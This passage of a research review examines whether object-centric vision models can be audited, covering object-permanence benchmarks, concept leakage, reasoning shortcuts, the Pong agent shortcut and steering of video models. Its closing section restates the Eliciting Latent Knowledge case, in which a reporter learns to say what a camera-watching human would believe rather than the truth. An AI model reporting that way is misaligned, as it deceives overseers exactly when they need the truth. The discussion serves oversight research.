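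The training also raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but compared with the results of other kinds of training, this gain no longer looks like confirmation. The table gives two scores for each kind of training, one for each way of combining the prediction errors. One method averages the errors using two frames of past video, and the other takes the smallest error over several lengths of past video.

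| Extra training | IntPhys, two frames (%) | IntPhys, smallest error (%) | *P*(present), moving ball after 1.07 s | *P*(present), ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.03 | At most 0.17 |
| Balls and boxes | 93.3 | 91.4 | – | 1.00 |
| Moving objects, no training on opened boxes | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.88 | At most 0.30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0.18 | At most 0.30 |
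| Objects jump to random places | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0.58 | At most 0.30 |

The model that learned to keep a ball in a box scored slightly lower than one that did not. A model trained on scenes where nothing moved scored almost as high, although it usually lost track of a moving ball. Even training on objects that jumped at random helped, probably in part because the model adapted to rendered scenes. The order of the last two rows changes with the scoring method.

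Conversely, a model can gain an expectation about a hidden object while its benchmark score collapses. After training on real hands, one model distinguished between closed hands that held a coin, had held one that was later removed, or had never held one. Yet its two training runs scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, well below chance. The hand test included only 8 events from one set of videos and 4 from another.

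*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, June 2026) tests four networks trained only on still images. It passes each video frame through a network separately, averages the frame's patches into one vector, and measures how smoothly the vectors change from frame to frame. They tend to change less smoothly when an event is impossible. Individually, the networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, all higher than V-JEPA 2. A majority vote of the four reached 77.5%, and a rule that follows the most confident network reached 93.3%, close to the human score of 96.4%.

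These networks process one frame at a time and can't carry information about a hidden ball from one frame to the next. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks represent physics. The researchers also compared one network's signal with recordings of brain activity that reflect how many objects a person is holding in mind. While the objects were behind a screen, the human signal stayed high and the network's fell towards zero. The two signals rose together only after the wrong number of objects had emerged.

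The highest published score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method with no memory of hidden objects. The task is to identify which of two videos is impossible, but the two can also differ in other ways that a model can detect. A high score shows that a model responds to some difference between the videos, but an auditor needs to know what the model represents while the object is out of sight.

### An entry for a covered mug

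If the entry "mug" disappears whenever a newspaper covers the mug, the entry means something closer to "visible mug surface" than to "mug" in the ordinary sense. An auditor who checked it against a thousand photographs of mugs in plain view would find no mistakes, but would still be wrong about what a robot using the model might do with the newspaper. To catch this, the auditor would have to cover the mug, move it while it is covered, and remove it unseen.

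The auditor would also have to check the right part of the model. In V-JEPA 2, a probe on the encoder would recover the contents of a closed box almost perfectly, yet the model's prediction for the opened box leaves them out. In slot-based models, a slot may persist but switch to a different object. If a newspaper covers a mug and the auditor then deletes the slot that had represented the mug, the newspaper may disappear instead.

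Xie and Alanwar did not apply their test to slot models, so nobody yet knows whether models with built-in objects would pass it. The first thing they would add is a model with built-in memory. The iSEE results are promising, but they show that an object returns to its slot and roughly where the model places it, while Xie and Alanwar's test measures whether the model predicts the object itself.

A fair comparison would start from one pretrained encoder and train two predictors on the same videos, one with slots and one without. The most revealing scene would be a ball carried in a closed box, because copying the last view of the ball isn't enough to predict what happens when the box opens. The slot predictor would have to predict that the ball will be there, unless the ball had left the frame before the box closed, and stop predicting it once the box turned out to be empty. If the slot predictor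 did this and the other predictor stayed at chance after the same training, building in objects would have a real advantage. If both succeeded, the training would matter more than the slots. The comparison should also run the slot predictor with and without a freezing rule like iSEE's, since that rule accounts for most of the improvement over SlotContrast in keeping an object in its slot, and a designer could add a similar memory to a model without slots.

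## Whether people understand the concepts and the model relies on them

Even if a model still lists a mug after it is covered, the model is hard to audit if people can't tell what its entries mean or if its decisions depend on something else. Researchers have seldom tested either point with real people. In the corrections to Neural Concept Binder's store, for example, a decision tree took the place of a human.

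### Finding a feature in a new picture

The most careful human experiment concerns a rival kind of list that has no built-in notion of an object. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each patch vector *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ Σₖ *z*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the dictionary's vector for feature *k*, and *z*ₖ is that feature's strength in the patch. Training makes the sum match *x* while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A feature might respond to fur or to the rim of a wheel, and it need not cover a whole object.

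In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the last layers of six Vision Transformers. Most of the dictionaries had 7,680 features. The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and tested the three features that mattered most to a classifier's decision about it. Participants saw an artificial image and photographs that strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps showing where it responded. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph.

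The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all points in the new photograph's heatmap. If *p* is the share of points with a response no stronger than the clicked one, and *p*ₘ is the same share for a point of average response, then a click above the average scores

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *p*ₘ) / (1 − *p*ₘ)

For example, if a click ranks above 90% of the points and the average response ranks above 60%, the click scores 0.875. A click on a point of average response scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. The table gives the results for 228 participants, about 40 per network. The last column shows how often each network's choice matched people's in the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 33%.

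| Network | Training | Finding features (%) | Odd-one-out agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 41.9 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that people understand the features of self-supervised and other general-purpose models less well than those of supervised models. Among networks of the same size, the supervised ViT-B beat the other four by at least 6 points, but the smaller supervised network did no better than DINOv3 or CLIP. Scores rose with odd-one-out agreement (a correlation of 0.84), though six networks is a small sample. Accuracy at naming the photographs did not predict the scores.

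People had more trouble with DINOv2's features than with those of any other network in the experiment, and many slot models for photographs start from DINO or DINOv2. Grouping the features into objects might make them easier to understand, but the experiment didn't test any slot models.

A companion study, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (2026), used the same task with 119 participants. A version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgements scored 86.8, compared with 71.2 for the original. The adjustment lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 84% to 77%. The adjusted model's features also responded to smaller, more sharply bounded regions, which may by itself make them easier to locate.

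Both studies calculate chance performance from the heatmaps. Neither compares the scores with those of people who click without seeing any examples, so some successful clicks may simply have landed on the main thing in the picture. People can also find a feature without knowing what it means. Someone could click on a mug's handle every time without knowing whether the feature stands for handles, curved edges or things to hold.

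### What user studies of slots have tested

BotCL is an image classifier that learns its own concepts through a mechanism based on Slot Attention. Each of its vectors represents the same concept in every image, whereas an ordinary slot can take any object. Wang, Li and colleagues tested BotCL with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023). They used 20 workers for each concept learned from handwritten digits and 30 for each concept learned from photographs of birds. The workers saw pictures with the concept's region highlighted and chose the phrases that best described it, or "None of them".

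For comparison, the researchers also showed random scribbles and regions that they had marked themselves. In the table, "found something" is the percentage of answers other than "None of them", and "same phrase" is the percentage of pairs of workers whose answers matched exactly.

| Highlighted regions | Digits, found something | Digits, same phrase | Birds, found something | Birds, same phrase |
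|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the researchers | 100.0 | 83.8 | 94.9 | 59.5 |
| BotCL | 82.5 | 58.1 | 87.4 | 53.0 |
| Random scribbles | 12.2 | 16.3 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

People could usually describe BotCL's bird concepts, and they agreed nearly as often as they did about regions marked by hand. But the concepts were less distinct from one another than the hand-marked regions were. The score for overlap between people's answers for different concepts, where lower is better, was 0.549 for BotCL on birds, compared with 0.512 for the hand-marked regions and 0.574 for the scribbles. The study didn't compare BotCL with a rival method, so it can't show that slots helped. Many of the concepts were parts, such as a head or a wing, rather than whole objects.

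OCEAN comes closer to a test of objects. Slot Attention divides a scene into slots, then two small networks take turns selecting a slot and predicting a class for the image until their predictions match. The selected objects form the explanation. In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) asked people to guess the model's answer from the explanation alone and to rate six statements about the explanation from 1 to 5. The table compares OCEAN with methods that highlight regions that influenced an already trained model. It gives the percentage of correct guesses on two sets of artificial scenes and the average rating.

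| Explanation | Multi-dSprites | CLEVR-Hans7 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 73 | 96 | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM, slot classifier | 85 | 81 | 3.2 |

OCEAN did best, but Teoh and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so readers cannot judge how reliable the differences are. The most useful result is in the bottom row, where a slot classifier explained with heatmaps received the lowest rating, below the same heatmaps on a network without slots. People may therefore have liked seeing a short sequence of complete objects, which a designer could also produce with a segmentation model.

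The raters were also judging explanations of a weaker classifier. On the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, where the misleading colour no longer helps, OCEAN was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a plain slot classifier. Teoh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to slots that mix size, colour and shape, and they caution that the ratings might not hold for real photographs.

Other papers offer only example images as evidence that people can understand the concepts. In *Concept-Centric Transformers*, Hong, Park and Pavlic report the accuracy of a slot-based classifier and show images for some of its concepts, such as five they selected from ten learned on ImageNet. They did not ask anyone else to interpret the concepts. Accuracy can't show whether people would understand them, because the best model for birds scored almost the same when trained with human concept labels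 (91.2%) as without them (90.9%). *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* likewise illustrates its model's readability with two examples, including a photograph in which the object list reveals a second pelican.

No published study appears to have tested slots and sparse autoencoders on the same people. The existing scores can't be compared, because one experiment asked people to click, another to choose a phrase and another to guess a class. There is better evidence that people can read sparse autoencoder features, but it covers only features that strongly influenced a decision. An auditor would have thousands of others to read.

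### A score of 0.73

Readable entries are of little use if the model's decisions depend on something they don't mention. Suppose a robot sorts red mugs into one box for intact mugs and another for cracked ones, and its concept list contains only "red". An honest list would be no help, because every mug is red. But during training, the score for "red" settles at 0.73 for intact mugs and 0.71 for cracked ones. The final step calculates

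100 × score − 72

and treats the mug as intact if the result is positive. The results are +1 and −1, so every mug goes into the right box. An auditor who read the scores would see two mugs that were probably red and no mention of cracks. If half the mugs are cracked, the true concept carries no information about the answer, while the score carries one full bit, enough to settle it.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that such a score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. The extra information can also be about another concept, as when the score for "red" reveals whether the mug has a handle. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls this inter-concept leakage, to distinguish it from leakage about the answer.

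A concept in BotCL can be readable and still leak, meaning that its score carries information missing from a person's description of it. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the model's accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues pushed them harder towards 0 or 1. They explain that the scores had carried extra information, such as how much of the picture the concept covered. A worker who described the concept as "yellow head" would have identified the right region without knowing that its size mattered.

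OCEAN could leak information in a different way. The part that chooses slots has access to the whole scene, while the part that predicts the class receives only the chosen slots and their index numbers. Since both parts train together, the choice of slots could come to encode the class. For example, choosing slot 3 first might come to mean "class 2", whatever slot 3 contains. Teoh and colleagues do not report a test for this.

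### Concepts labelled by another model

Experts' labels for concepts are expensive, so designers often get them from a vision-language model instead. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues compared such labels with human ones on rendered shapes, photographs of celebrities and photographs of birds. The quality of the models' labels varied greatly. Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects, had an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 on the birds. CLIP was the best of the three models tested on the shapes, but averaged only 0.32 and 0.30 there.

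To measure leakage, they rank the concepts by how closely their true values are related to the answer, starting with the least related. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's values for the same concepts, and record how much better the second does. If that advantage is gap(ℓ), with negative values counted as zero, the leakage over *k* concepts is

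LEAK = Σ gap(ℓ) / (*k* × *Z*)

where *Z* is 1 minus the average score with true values. For example, suppose the true values of the first one, two and three concepts give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the model's values give 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The gaps add up to 0.6 and *Z* is 0.3, so the leakage is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67.

The table compares concept bottlenecks trained on human labels with "label-free" ones, which are trained on CLIP's labels instead. The answer score is F1. The concept score measures how well the model ranks images with a concept above images without it, and random ranking scores about 0.5.

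| Images | Concept labels | Answer score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Rendered shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrities | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With CLIP's labels, the models answered almost as well, or better, using concepts that were worse than random by this measure. Current vision-language models would probably label coloured shapes much better than the ones Debole and colleagues used. But the human-labelled model for celebrities also leaked substantially, so better labels would not remove the problem. The bird results show that low leakage doesn't make concepts accurate.

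### Right answers from swapped concepts

A model can also reach correct answers through concepts with the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its "red light" concept responds to both, the car still stops whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous under a new rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, because the car may record a pedestrian as a red light and proceed.

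Giving each object its own slot rules out some of these shortcuts. Suppose each picture shows two mugs, each red or blue, and a model has to answer "same colour" or "different". The model reports two colours, and a fixed rule compares them to produce the answer. The model is trained only on the correct answers. The table shows two ways it could get every answer right for the wrong reasons.

| True colours (left, right) | Answer | Shortcut using both mugs | Shortcut swapping names |
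|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Same | Red, red | Blue, blue |
| Red, blue | Different | Red, blue | Blue, red |
| Blue, red | Different | Red, blue | Red, blue |
| Blue, blue | Same | Red, red | Red, red |

In the first shortcut, the model always calls the left mug red and calls the right mug red only if the two match. The entry for the right mug therefore describes a relation between the mugs. A model without separate objects can do this because it can use the whole picture to fill in each entry. For each picture, two of the four possible pairs of colour names give the right answer. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to name the colours in the four pictures and get every answer right, but only one of them names every colour correctly.

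If the model has to name each mug's colour from that mug's slot alone, only 2 of the 16 remain, the correct one and the one that swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. Slots can't exclude the swap because the rule treats the two colours alike, but a single labelled mug would. In this example, object structure therefore greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but some labelling is still necessary.

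Even this advantage requires each slot to represent only one object. If the right mug's slot also contains a trace of the left mug, the first shortcut becomes possible again. The slots that Brady and colleagues tested did contain traces of other objects. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) adds that slots may support an accurate classifier without separating the objects as a rule requires, for instance if one slot covers both mugs.

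Counting the shortcuts by hand is practical only for tiny problems. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, like the one between red and blue. It also proves that deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, which means no known method can decide this efficiently in every case.

### Checks on reliance

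The simplest defence against leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step. In the sorting example, 0.73 and 0.71 both become 1, the formula gives 28 for every mug, and the robot stops detecting cracks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks and notes that models tend to leak more when they represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Neural Concept Binder's codes are discrete for a similar reason. But rounding doesn't fix swapped concepts, and if a model has many yes-or-no entries, information could still be hidden in the ones that seem irrelevant.

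Another check, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), replaces the model's concept values with the true ones and compares accuracy before and after. If the model relies only on what the concepts mean, accuracy should not fall. The same paper retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the image or its class, so any accuracy above guessing must come from information that bypasses the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test, but a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

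Correcting every concept at once can hide a swap. If the swapped model reports two red mugs as blue and an auditor corrects both, the answer is still "same". If the auditor corrects only the left mug, the answer changes to "different", which is wrong and exposes the swap. An auditor should therefore change one concept of one object at a time, which is possible when the list has separate entries for each object but not when the entries are summed.

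Such tests also have to measure the classifier's decision itself. Wang and colleagues removed single concepts from BotCL and showed that, without the vertical stroke, the model redrew a 9 as a 0. For birds, they showed which other pictures the model treated as similar after the removal. Both results are informative, but the researchers selected the examples, and neither result measures how often removing a concept would change the classifier's answer.

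The remaining check is how much of the decision the concept list explains. A low leakage score doesn't show this, because a model can score low when its answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed leakage for four kinds of concept model. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108 for leakage about the answer. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

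Researchers can measure how much the model relies on the list by cutting off the other input to its final step. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, the full model gives 90%, and the same model gives 70% with only the list. The list then accounts for 20 of the 40 points above guessing, or half. Researchers have to test the original model this way, because a new classifier trained on the list would show only what the list could explain, even if the model doesn't use it.

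### Testing whether objects help people

To find out whether object structure itself makes a list easier to understand, researchers would have to change only that structure. They could use the same sparse autoencoder method to train three dictionaries of equal size on one frozen network. The first would use single patch vectors. The second would use the average of the patch vectors inside each object's mask, since slots lose information. The third would use averages over random connected regions of the same sizes as the objects. The third dictionary is needed because people might do better with any compact region, as the results for the adjusted DINOv2 suggest.

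The same kind of classifier would then answer questions from each list alone, with similar accuracy. Participants would be randomly assigned to the lists and see the same number of examples in the same format. They would then predict how the classifier's answer would change after someone deleted or altered an entry. This task tests both whether people understand the entries and whether the classifier relies on them, without favouring entries that are merely easy to locate. It should include pairs such as a red mug beside a blue book and a blue mug beside a red book, where representing objects separately ought to help most.

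If people predicted best with the object list, object structure would give auditors an advantage. If they did just as well with random regions, the benefit would come from having larger units. If they did just as well with single patches, designers would have little reason to build in objects for readability. A fourth list made from actual slot vectors would show how much of any advantage remains in the models researchers now train.

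## What an auditor could catch with a list of objects, and what would be missed

The researchers in the CLEVR-Hans3 experiment already knew about the misleading colour when they searched Neural Concept Binder's codes for it. An auditor would also want to find faults that nobody suspects. The best example of such a fault comes from Pong, a video game in which two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth.

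### A fault in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Most such agents compute each move directly from the image. The new agents, called SCoBots, do it in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with the class, size, colour, and current and previous position of each.
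2. A relation extractor applies fixed functions to the list, such as the distance between two objects along one axis.
3. An action selector picks a move from the resulting numbers. It is a small neural network during training, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

The agent identifies objects in the frames, computes relations between the objects, and chooses a move from those relations without access to the image. In a skiing game, for example, one path through the decision tree led to "right" because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

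In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the opponent's height and the ball's height correlated at 0.996, so an agent that copies the opponent's height is nearly always level with the ball.

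To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that learn from images. Heatmaps for the ordinary agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list and trained a new agent. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points.

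| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBot before the correction | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBot after the correction | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Ordinary agent | 16.4 | About random |
| Human | 14.6 | – |
| Random moves | −20.7 | – |

The ordinary scores show neither the fault nor the repair. They also don't isolate the effect of deleting the opponent, because the researchers removed other items, such as colours, at the same time. But the new agent can't rely on the opponent's position, because it never receives that information.

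Such faults are probably common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. The agents' scores dropped sharply across several training methods and network designs, while people coped with the changes.

Deleting an entry can't fix every fault. In Kangaroo, the fault was in the reward, because agents earned more by punching monkeys than by climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level. The list made this reward easy to write, but people can also use it to write a bad one. In the skiing game, the first extra reward was based on the skier's position relative to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The researchers had to add a second reward,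 for speed.

### What people supplied by hand

A program called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory, so the SCoBots did not learn to find them. People chose the properties, the relation functions and the items to delete. The fault was easy to see partly because they had included the distance between objects among the functions. When the researchers trained neural versions of the agents with 5% of objects missing and small random errors in position, the agents did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

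In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced OCAtari with an object finder trained without labels and converted the action selector into if-then rules instead of a tree. The table shows the best average score from four versions of each agent.

| Source of the objects | Action selector | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
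| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Found without labels | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Found without labels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the fully readable agent with learned objects did almost as well as the one with perfect objects. But this was the best of four versions, and the other three scored between −3.2 and −7.6. In Boxing, the rule-based agent scored about 40 points lower with learned objects. In the skiing game, the object finder labelled many trees as the player. An auditor reading that list would find a sensible rule about "the player" and not know that it sometimes applied to a tree.

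People still supplied part of the structure by setting the number of objects of each class in advance. The system filled in zeros for missing objects and discarded extra ones, so a second ball would never have reached the rules.

### The cost of reading a list

A person can read the whole list for Pong because only three things move. Neural Concept Binder's lists for rendered scenes are much longer. The following calculation uses invented but modest figures to illustrate how much work checking one might take.

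Suppose a list has 16 blocks with 8 concepts each, or 128 entries. An auditor who views 30 random examples of every entry must look at 3,840 images. At ten seconds per image, this takes almost 11 hours.

If a share *p* of an entry's examples don't fit its description, the probability that 30 random examples all fit is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

This equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.095. An auditor who finds no mismatch in 30 examples can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the entry's error rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 examples per entry, or 38,272 images and about 106 hours in total.

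The 95% confidence level applies to each entry separately. If all 128 entries had an error rate of 9.5%, about six would pass. To be 95% confident that no entry has an error rate above 10%, the auditor would need 75 clean examples of each, or 9,600 images.

A concept's meaning may also change when it is combined with others. A code might mean "red" on smooth objects but "red or brown" on rough ones. There are 120 pairs of blocks, each with 8 × 8 pairs of concepts, so an auditor would have 7,680 pairs of concepts to check.

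| What the auditor checks | Number | Images, at 30 each | Hours, at 10 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 128 | 3,840 | 11 |
| Pairs from different blocks | 7,680 | 230,400 | 640 |
| Triples from different blocks | 286,720 | 8,601,600 | About 24,000 |
| Full descriptions of one object | 8¹⁶, or about 281 trillion | – | – |

An auditor can estimate how often the list is wrong overall by checking a random sample of objects. If a sample of 299 objects has no wrong descriptions, the overall error rate is probably below 1%, however many combinations are possible. But this sample would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs only in one rare combination, which may be the fault that matters.

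Delfosse and colleagues avoided most of this effort by starting from a decision and reading only the entries it used. This is the most practical way to use a long list, although it misses entries that matter only in situations nobody has tried. Designers can also shorten the list by adding the objects' concepts together, as in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, but then an auditor can't tell which object is red.

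All these figures cover only whether the entries fit their descriptions. Examples can't reveal leakage, or whether the model uses an entry at all.

### When the list belongs to a different model

Most current systems that accept images have no list of objects for an auditor to read. In the standard design, which Dey and colleagues follow, a language model receives dense features instead. Companies publish little about how their strongest models process images, but those models probably use dense features too.

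Developers also have little reason to switch to slots. Dense DINOv2 features outscored the best slot model on MME, the broad test of perception and reasoning, by 114 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and by 253 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. The performance lost by using slots therefore seems to grow as language models improve.

An auditor could instead train a slot model on the same images, or even on the same dense features, and read its list. But that list would describe the slot model rather than the system under audit. It might contain a clean entry for "mug" while the audited system relied on the wood grain of the desk.

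Such a list can still suggest what to test. In Pong, the researchers found the fault by reading a SCoBot's tree, then hid the opponent and found that ordinary agents failed in the same way. That test, not the SCoBot's list, provided the evidence about the ordinary agents. The tree suggested a useful test because both kinds of agent had learned the same shortcut. If only the ordinary agents had learned it, the tree would have given no reason to hide the opponent.

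To show that a list matches a dense model, an auditor would need to find each entry's counterpart in the dense features, change it, and check that the model's output changes as expected from the entry's description.

### Testing entries by changing them

Several research groups tried this kind of test on video models in 2026. They used steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs, usually by pushing them in a direction that a probe has linked to a concept.

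In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to tell possible from impossible videos using the fifth layer of VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. The probe was right 70.1% of the time. It classified every video as impossible when Alam added the probe's direction to the model's vectors, and every video as possible when Alam subtracted it.

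This result says little about the model, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect. If *w* is the list of the probe's weights and *h* is the vector it reads, its score is *w* · *h* plus a constant. Adding *α* units of the probe's direction at that layer gives

*w* · (*h* + *αw*/‖*w*‖) = *w* · *h* + *α*‖*w*‖

The score rises by the same amount whatever the video shows, so a large enough push must change the answer. Alam also found that pushes after the fifth layer had no effect and concluded that the physics is localised at or before that layer. But changing a later layer can't alter what a probe reads from an earlier one.

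In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tried to change the direction in which a ball appears to move in video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, and measured the result with probes. Pushing along one probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. Pushing along all the directions they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. Reading the direction of motion took about 40 to 50 independent features, so an auditor who deleted one would barely change the concept.

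They also found that the features for direction of motion overlapped very little with those that distinguish possible from impossible videos. An auditor of these models who had checked "moving left" for one task would therefore have to check it again for the other, although a person might expect one entry to serve both.

The most convincing test measured the videos a model produced. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They used 52 starting points from which each generator normally showed a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the steps, they pushed the generator's internal vectors towards "rolling right". A separate program then tracked the ball in the finished video.

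| Result (% of videos) | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards "right": ball rolls right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Text prompt asks for "right": ball rolls right | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Pushed towards "left": ball rolls right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushed towards "left": ball still rolls left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the generators use something the probe found. In the last row, the ball was already rolling left, so a clean push to the left should have changed nothing. But two thirds of the Open-Sora videos no longer showed a ball clearly rolling left, so the push probably damaged many of them.

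The probe also had a separate set of weights for every position in the video, so it may have learned where a ball should appear in each frame of this particular scene rather than a general concept of rolling right. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities, such as speed or gravity. Steering also failed when they averaged the weights into a single vector for the whole video.

Their other results suggest that a list of objects could tell an auditor where to place probes. In Wan 2.1, a probe that read only the patches around the object explained 92% of the variation in gravity between videos, while one that averaged all the patches explained 13%. However, the object positions in this test came from a physics simulator. The probes also needed adjustment for each new scene. When the researchers changed the background, object, viewpoint or number of balls, the median share explained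 was only 16%. After they rescaled the readings using ten labelled videos of the new scene, it rose to 88% for Wan 2.1, but only to 30% for Open-Sora.

An auditor also has to decide which layer to change, and the layer where a concept is easiest to read may be the wrong one. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in three video generators and used a probe to measure how much less plausible the finished videos became. In a small, 30-layer version of Wan, plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22, but noise reduced it most around layers 3 to 5. Noise added to early layers passes through more of the network, which could explain part of the difference.

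### Translating what people cannot check

These tests need a person or a program to judge whether the output changed correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case where people can't judge this. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A model good enough to predict the whole sequence of events might represent the theft, but the owners would still see a diamond.

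Suppose the owners train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the model's representation into human terms would do just as well as one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

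The translation is difficult because the model may represent the world with a different set of things and categories than people use (a different ontology). It might predict the video very well without any part that corresponds to "the diamond". A reporter would then have to assemble the answer from many parts, and the owners would have no obvious way to tell a good translation from a bad one.

A shared notion of objects would make one part of this easier. If the model represented the diamond as a bounded thing that persists when hidden and follows a connected path, the owners could look for one entry with those properties. They could stage ordinary removals, check which entry changed, and have the reporter use that entry instead of the whole network. Tracking the object could also expose a swap, because a glass copy that looks the same as the diamond would enter the vault by its own path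 and so have a separate entry.

A list of objects and their paths would not show whether the original object was a diamond or glass, since both move in the same way. It also would not answer questions such as whether the person who removed the diamond had permission, because the objects and their paths could be identical either way.

The entry could also be wrong about whether an object is present at all. "Diamond in the vault" might mean "diamond visible to the camera", just as an entry for "mug" might mean only its visible surface. The owners could test for this by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and removing the diamond behind it. If the entry still indicated a diamond, they would know it followed the picture. If it changed correctly, they would have evidence about that trick, but not about tricks they hadn't thought of.
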